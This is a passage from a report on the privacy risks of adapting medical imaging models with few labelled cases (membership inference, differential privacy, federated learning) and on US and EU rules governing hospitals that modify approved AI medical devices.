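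The share of flagged people who were in the training data depends on what fraction of all candidates were in it, just as the share of positive test results that are correct depends on how common the disease is. With a true-positive rate of 0.5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 36% of the flagged people were in the data if one candidate in ten was, and about 5% if one in 100 was. Repeated runs also flagged very different sets of images. An attacker might therefore have trouble proving that any one person was in the data.

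These results are reassuring for models trained on large datasets, but they are little evidence about few-shot models, because CIFAR-10 provided thousands of training images per class. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images spread over ten times as many classes, and there the attack still identified 2.4% of training-set members after the same precautions. Members would probably be much easier to identify if the model were trained on only a handful of examples per class.

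Two of the attacker's difficulties may also be smaller for a few-shot medical model. Training hundreds of imitations takes a lot of computation if each is a full network, but much less if the hospital trained only a head on a public encoder. And if the disease is rare, members can make up a large share of the candidates. If a hospital labelled ten of the 15 local patients with a rare cancer, an attacker who knows who the 15 are starts with a two-in-three chance of being right when guessing that any one of them is a member.

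### The cost of differential privacy

Developers usually make training differentially private by changing how each step updates the weights. The program calculates how each patient's case would change the weights, shrinks any change longer than a limit C, adds up the results and then adds random noise:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$$

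Here g_i is the change computed from patient i's case, B is the number of patients in the step and σ sets the amount of noise. The limit keeps any one patient's effect small, and the noise hides what remains.

The total noise added is the same for any number of patients, so averaging over fewer patients leaves more noise in the update. For example, consider a two-class head with 2,048 weights, where C = 1 and σ = 2. With 20 patients, the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives the noise a length of about 4.5 over all the weights. The useful part of the update has a length of at most 1. With 2,000 patients, the length of the noise falls to about 0.045.

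In *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification*, Tobaben, Shysheya and colleagues (2023) used everyday images to compare private models with ordinary ones trained on five or ten examples per class. To match the ordinary models' accuracy, the private ones needed about four to eight times as many examples at ε = 8 and 20 to 35 times as many at ε = 1. A hospital with ten labelled images per class would need roughly 200 to 350 at ε = 1. Retraining only the head required the smallest increase, because it adds noise to fewer weights.

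With ten or fewer examples per class, the private models performed poorly. With 100 examples per class, a private model exceeded 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 even at ε = 1. But on photographs of house numbers, which differ more from the pretraining images, accuracy was just over 20% at ε = 2. Attacks on the few-shot models showed that those trained without privacy protection were highly vulnerable, and that only strict privacy settings protected them well.

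Medical results look better, mostly because the datasets are larger. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025) reviewed 74 studies in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* and found that performance usually stayed close to that of models trained without differential privacy at ε between 5 and 10, but often fell severely near 1. The table shows some of the results they collected, with ε in brackets.

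| Images and measure | No privacy protection | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, AUROC | 0.897 | 0.874 (7.9) | 0.840 (0.5) |
| Abdominal CT, AUROC | 0.997 | 0.993 (8) | 0.920 (0.5) |
| MRI, accuracy | 90.1% | 90.0% (10) | 81.6% (1) |
| Skin images, accuracy | 69.1% | 61.2% (10) | 43.0% (3) |

The looser settings formally guarantee very little. At ε = 10, one patient's record can make an outcome up to about 22,000 times as likely, so the guarantee rules out almost no attacks. The noise does make known attacks less successful in practice, but the evidence for this protection comes from experiments, not from the mathematical proof that makes differential privacy attractive.

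The starting weights strongly affect the AUROC of a differentially private network. In *The role of self-supervised pretraining in differentially private medical image analysis*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained chest X-ray networks on five collections. On the smallest, VinDr-CXR, a network trained without differential privacy had an AUROC of 0.928. With differential privacy at ε below 1, the AUROC was 0.714 when training started from weights learned on labelled everyday photographs, 0.795 from weights learned on unlabelled ones, and 0.894 from weights learned on the same five labels in the Boston X-rays of MIMIC-CXR.

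The remaining gap was larger on three other collections. The paper's text puts it at about 1.5 to 3 percentage points, but its results show 3.5 to 5.6. Even VinDr-CXR supplied 15,000 training images, so the study does not show what a hospital could expect from 20 images.

How much privacy protection reduces a text model's performance can vary between datasets. *Learning to Diagnose Privately* (Bhattacharjee, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used LoRA to train language models to find abnormalities in radiology reports. Privacy protection lowered the F1 score only from 0.90 to 0.88 on chest X-ray reports, but from 0.78 to 0.59 on CT reports, which the paper still describes as "comparable" performance. Without protection, models fine-tuned on the reports could complete a partial report with passages from the original. This is a more direct leak than revealing whether a patient's data was used in training,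 and a hospital should consider it before sharing any model fine-tuned to write reports.

Differential privacy can also widen the gaps between patient groups. The limit C reduces the influence of unusual cases, which tend to produce large changes to the model, and a small group has fewer patients to outweigh the noise. Mohammadi and colleagues found that few of the 74 studies measured such gaps, but in one study on speech disorders, the noise worsened results more for some age groups than for others. Patients with rare conditions, who may be the easiest to identify without differential privacy, may therefore also be the worst served by a model trained with it.

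### Patients at the source hospitals

An adapted model can also reveal who was in the original training data. Abascal, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*, attacked networks after fine-tuning them for a new task with different labels. The attack uses the model's scores for all the new labels, because a memorised image can affect several of them. In one example, networks pretrained on a picture of a dugong, a sea mammal, later gave it higher scores for "elephant" and "platypus" than networks that had not been pretrained on it, although "dugong" was no longer a possible label.

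At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack on one original network identified 37.2% of its training images. After fine-tuning that changed only the head, the attacker could still identify 20.7%. This fell to 11.0% when fine-tuning changed the last two blocks of layers, and to 7.7% when it changed the last three, which hold 96% of the weights. Retraining every layer of a different network, for a task that had little in common with its original one, left 0.5% of its original training images identifiable.

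Hospitals that retrain only the head, which is often the safest choice with few labels, may therefore pass on the most information about the source hospitals' patients. Adding noise during local training protects only the local patients. The same limit applies to the private X-ray networks that started from MIMIC-CXR. Only the original developer can protect the source patients, by training the first model privately or by using data that may be made public. These experiments used everyday images, so the rates for medical models could be quite different.

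### Federated learning and its limits

In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server. The server averages the changes, sends the new model back, and the cycle repeats. The weight changes can contain patient information. For small datasets, *Federated Learning for Medical Image Analysis* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is therefore too generous in saying that federated learning aligns with HIPAA and the GDPR because hospitals do not have to share data.

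A hospital with one labelled image shows why. If it trains only the head, the change that one training step makes to the weights for class c is

$$\Delta w_c=-\eta\,(p_c-y_c)\,v$$

where η is the learning rate, p_c is the model's probability for the class, y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and v is the patient's features. The update is simply the patient's features multiplied by a number. With 20 images, the features of all 20 are mixed together, which makes them harder to separate. If the hospital also trains the encoder, an attacker may be able to reconstruct an approximate image from the update. Mohammadi and colleagues report that noise made such reconstructions substantially worse but did not end the leakage.

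Hospitals can encrypt their updates so that the server sees only the total. This hides each hospital's contribution from the server but does not protect the finished model, which anyone with access to it can attack. Full protection again requires noise. Few-shot methods have a practical advantage here because they change few weights, so hospitals have fewer values to send. On a federated image benchmark, Tobaben and colleagues (2023) cut the number of values sent in each round from 11.9 million to 17,000, and their private model was more accurate than the previous best.

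Pooling examples across hospitals reduces the risk to each patient. If 50 hospitals contribute ten examples per class, the shared model learns from 500 per class, and the square-root law suggests the attacker's advantage falls to about a seventh. But the shared model learns an average of the hospitals' labelling habits. If each hospital then adapts it to its own ten examples per class, much of the original risk returns.

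### Attacks on few-shot medical models

The experiments on Patch Camelyon are the closest evidence for few-shot medical imaging, but they treat each patch of tissue as a separate record. A real patient may contribute hundreds of patches or slices, and an attacker could combine the evidence from all of them. The attacker might also have a different scan of the same person instead of the one used in training, which should make the attack harder. There are no reliable estimates of how large either effect is.

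To measure the risk, researchers could adapt public medical models with one to a few dozen labelled patients per class, using the methods hospitals are likely to choose, and then attack each adapted model. They would count patients instead of images, set the thresholds without access to the target model's training data, and report results for the most exposed patients as well as the average. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% takes thousands of people who were not in the training data, because 1,000 would yield only one false alarm on average. They would also have to compare what an attacker can learn from answers alone, from confidence scores and from the weights, since a hospital can choose which of these to release.

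Models already in circulation could also be tested if their developers disclosed which patients' data they had used. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) tests Llemr, a language model fine-tuned on health records, for which the original model and the lists of training and test cases were available. A similar study of imaging models would give European hospitals the evidence that the EDPB's test requires.

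## Whether a hospital may change an approved model

Even a hospital with a legal basis for using its patients' scans may not be free to adapt a model it has bought. Software intended to help diagnose or treat patients is usually a medical device in law, and regulators decide whether to authorise it based on tests of one version. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after it goes on sale, reports that more than 1,500 machine-learning devices had been authorised in the United States by June 2026 and that manufacturers generally keep such models locked.

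Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, write that updating a model in the European Union may require a new assessment, and that the paperwork and cost often lead manufacturers to sell a model that never changes. Cobbaert works for Philips, so the paper partly reflects a manufacturer's experience.

### What counts as a change

Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already authorised. According to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), the manufacturer must submit a new notification for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use.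 This requirement does not depend on how many weights change, and *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) points out that a LoRA adapter can have a large effect in use despite its small size.

Regulators rely on a product's sensitivity and specificity when they authorise it, so even a new alarm threshold can count as a change to the device. If the manufacturer offers a range of thresholds and has tested them, choosing one is ordinary use. Setting a threshold outside that range probably counts as a change.

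New input processing can also count as a change to the model. The FDA lists data normalization and the use of images from other makes of scanner among the changes a manufacturer might plan in advance. Its guidance covers only changes that would generally need a new submission, so a hospital can't assume it may correct stain colours or swap low frequencies before the model receives an image.

Local fine-tuning is the clearest case of a change, since it produces a model that the regulator has never assessed. The FDA calls updates to a model's weights during use "automatic modifications". It will consider them, but warns that they add complexity and suggests that manufacturers limit how far the updates can go.

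### Planning changes in advance

A manufacturer that expects to update a model can ask the FDA to authorise the updates together with the product. To do so, it submits a predetermined change control plan. Later changes that follow the authorised plan need no new submission. The FDA's final guidance of August 2025 recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their benefits and risks.

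Under the FDA's 2024 guidance, the manufacturer explains in its plan how it will collect and label new data and keep the test cases separate. It names the parts of the model it may retrain and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data. It sets the pass mark in advance and compares each new version with both the original and the latest one. If a version fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the result and does not release the update. The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan is, and departing from that plan generally makes the product illegal to sell.

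A plan can include site-specific versions, which the FDA calls "local adaptations", but the manufacturer has to say which local conditions justify them. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for patients with a particular condition, tests it as planned and installs the new version only at the sites concerned. It doesn't need a new submission. In a variant of the example, it does need one, because it has to determine the correct answers by a different method from the one in the plan.

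If a plan specifies one way of labelling, retraining on labels made another way would fall outside it, which matters to hospitals with their own labelling habits. The FDA also generally expects test data to come from several sites that did not supply training data. But a version for one hospital has to work for that hospital's patients, and the guidance does not explain how a manufacturer should reconcile the two.

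The FDA addresses the guidance to manufacturers, who must develop and test each change under their own quality system. A plan therefore does not permit a hospital to retrain the model, although hospital technicians may install the manufacturer's changes.

### A heart ultrasound product with a plan

Caption Health's AutoEF software estimates ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software* summarises the plan for changes that the agency authorised in February 2023. Under this plan, the company may train the model on more data, add new ultrasound views, improve how the software runs its algorithms and make them faster.

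Estimates that combine several views must have a root mean square deviation from the experts' values of no more than 9.2 percentage points. This measure gives large errors extra weight. The original model's deviation was 7.21 points, so an update could do somewhat worse and still meet this criterion, though the summary lists only the main criteria. The plan also requires a minimum share of new cases in each test set and limits how often the company can reuse a test set.

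Caption Health locks the model before each release and intends to supply the same version throughout the United States, with no site-specific versions. The FDA has since added this type of product to federal regulations. The Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) requires the labelling to list compatible scanners, current performance and a version history.

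At least one manufacturer has used its plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a form of lung scarring. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity. In patient subgroups, it could perform no more than a set margin worse than the previous version.

Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) are still uncommon. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. An FDA medical officer whom Allyn quotes in the Radiological Society of North America's daily bulletin put the number at more than 110 devices. The two counts may cover different periods or kinds of device.

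### European device law

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), an independent organisation called a notified body must assess most diagnostic software before it goes on sale. A significant change can require another assessment. Khan and Saeed (2026) note in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that the official guidance on such changes covers only products certified before the MDR. For other products, manufacturers and notified bodies handle changes mainly through the manufacturer's quality system.

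Under Article 16 of the MDR, anyone who alters a device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A hospital that fine-tunes a purchased model could therefore become its legal manufacturer.

A hospital may be able to avoid the usual assessment under Article 5(5), which exempts devices that a hospital makes and uses itself, provided that it does not make them on an industrial scale or pass them to another legal entity. The hospital must also justify its claim that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs at an appropriate level of performance. A local test in which the unchanged model did badly would help support that claim. But it's uncertain whether a fine-tuned commercial model counts as a device the hospital has made.

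In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans to the MDR and loosening the conditions of the in-house exemption. The proposal, still under negotiation in late August 2026, would let hospitals pass their devices to other hospitals for reasons such as patient health, and keep using them for ten years after an equivalent product appears. Freyer and colleagues welcome the lower barriers but warn that software could stay in routine use for years without a notified body's oversight. They also think a company could avoid assessment by supplying software that a hospital then puts into service under its own name.

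### When a hospital becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. A hospital is normally a deployer, but under Article 25 it becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. High-risk systems include medical AI that a notified body must assess. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or the intended purpose. Such a modification requires a new assessment.

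Khan and Saeed interpret this to include any retraining that alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the product's technical documentation. The provision is unsettled, but successful fine-tuning would almost always meet their description. The hospital would then have to state in the instructions for use how accurate its version is. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that the Act does not prescribe how to measure accuracy. The original provider must, where relevant, tell the new provider about known limitations and ways the system fails.

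An amendment to the AI Act, in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education. The Commission may drop some of the requirements for medical devices where the MDR already gives equivalent protection, and has until August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. In late 2026, a European hospital that wants to modify a model therefore has to check the MDR first.

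### One tested version or many

Manufacturers and regulators prefer a single version partly because its faults are easier to find. Suppose a fault harms one patient in 1,000, and 100 hospitals each use the model on 1,000 patients. If they share a version, about 100 cases point to the same problem. If each hospital has its own version, each sees about one case and could easily dismiss it as chance. A shared version also makes clear who has to correct the fault.

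On 1 April 2026, the FDA refused to exempt radiology AI from 510(k) review, which takes place before sale. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency added that a past clearance does not prove that a manufacturer is competent to develop future devices. The FDA would probably be at least as cautious about a hospital that has never had a device cleared.

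Hospitals and researchers answer that a locked model can get worse without anyone noticing. A gradual decline is not a reportable event, so *AEGIS* argues that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture it. Tests done before sale may also be a poor guide to how a model will perform at a particular hospital. AutoEF's main study had 186 patients from three institutions, and 90 of them were scanned on the same model of Philips scanner. Five of the nine scanner models were each used for fewer than ten patients. The study found no statistically significant differences between scanners, but with groups that small it could have missed a large difference.

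The case for testing an approved model locally is stronger than the case for changing it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* calls for local validation, but also warns that evidence for one version does not automatically support a modified one. Even small corrections need checking, since *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* found that adjusting a single parameter to local skin images was unreliable. A hospital can test a model without becoming a manufacturer because testing does not change the product.

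### How the four approaches fit the rules

| Ease of fit | Approach | Most plausible route | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One model, unchanged | Follow the manufacturer's instructions | The right local threshold may lie outside the tested range |
| 2 | Fine-tuning on a larger local dataset | The manufacturer retrains the model under an authorised plan | Few products have plans, and a plan may exclude local versions |
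| 3 | Few-shot adaptation | The same | A handful of cases cannot show that the new version passes |
| 4 | Adaptation on unlabelled images | The manufacturer builds the procedure into the product and tests it | Continuing updates create versions that nobody has tested |

Fine-tuning usually changes the model more than few-shot adaptation does, but it ranks higher because a hospital with a large labelled dataset can set some of it aside for the acceptance test. If a few-shot project also had enough test cases, the two would rank about equally.

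Adaptation on unlabelled images ranks last because some methods carry their adjustments from one patient to the next. A method that restores the original model after each patient fits the rules much better, since the manufacturer can test the whole procedure in advance as if it were a fixed program. Correcting the image with a fixed formula has the same advantage. In both cases, the manufacturer must still include the step before authorisation or cover it in a plan.

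### Who answers for a local version

The rules do not clearly distinguish using a product from changing it. Selecting a threshold from the manual is use, and retraining the encoder is a change. Putting ten of the hospital's own labelled examples into a prompt is harder to classify, because it alters the answers but not the product's weights. Under the AI Act, much depends on what the provider planned in advance, but Khan and Saeed observe that the Act does not specify how detailed that plan must be.

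Responsibility is hardest to assign when a manufacturer supplies a retraining tool and the hospital runs it on its own patients. Dedalus's tool for German hospitals is close to this case, except that the company's engineers operate it. If the manufacturer is responsible for the result, it must vouch for a model trained on scans that privacy law may prevent it from seeing. If the hospital is responsible, it takes on a manufacturer's duties, which few hospitals have the staff to meet. The two can agree in a purchase contract who does the testing and who pays when something goes wrong, but the law determines which of them counts as the manufacturer.
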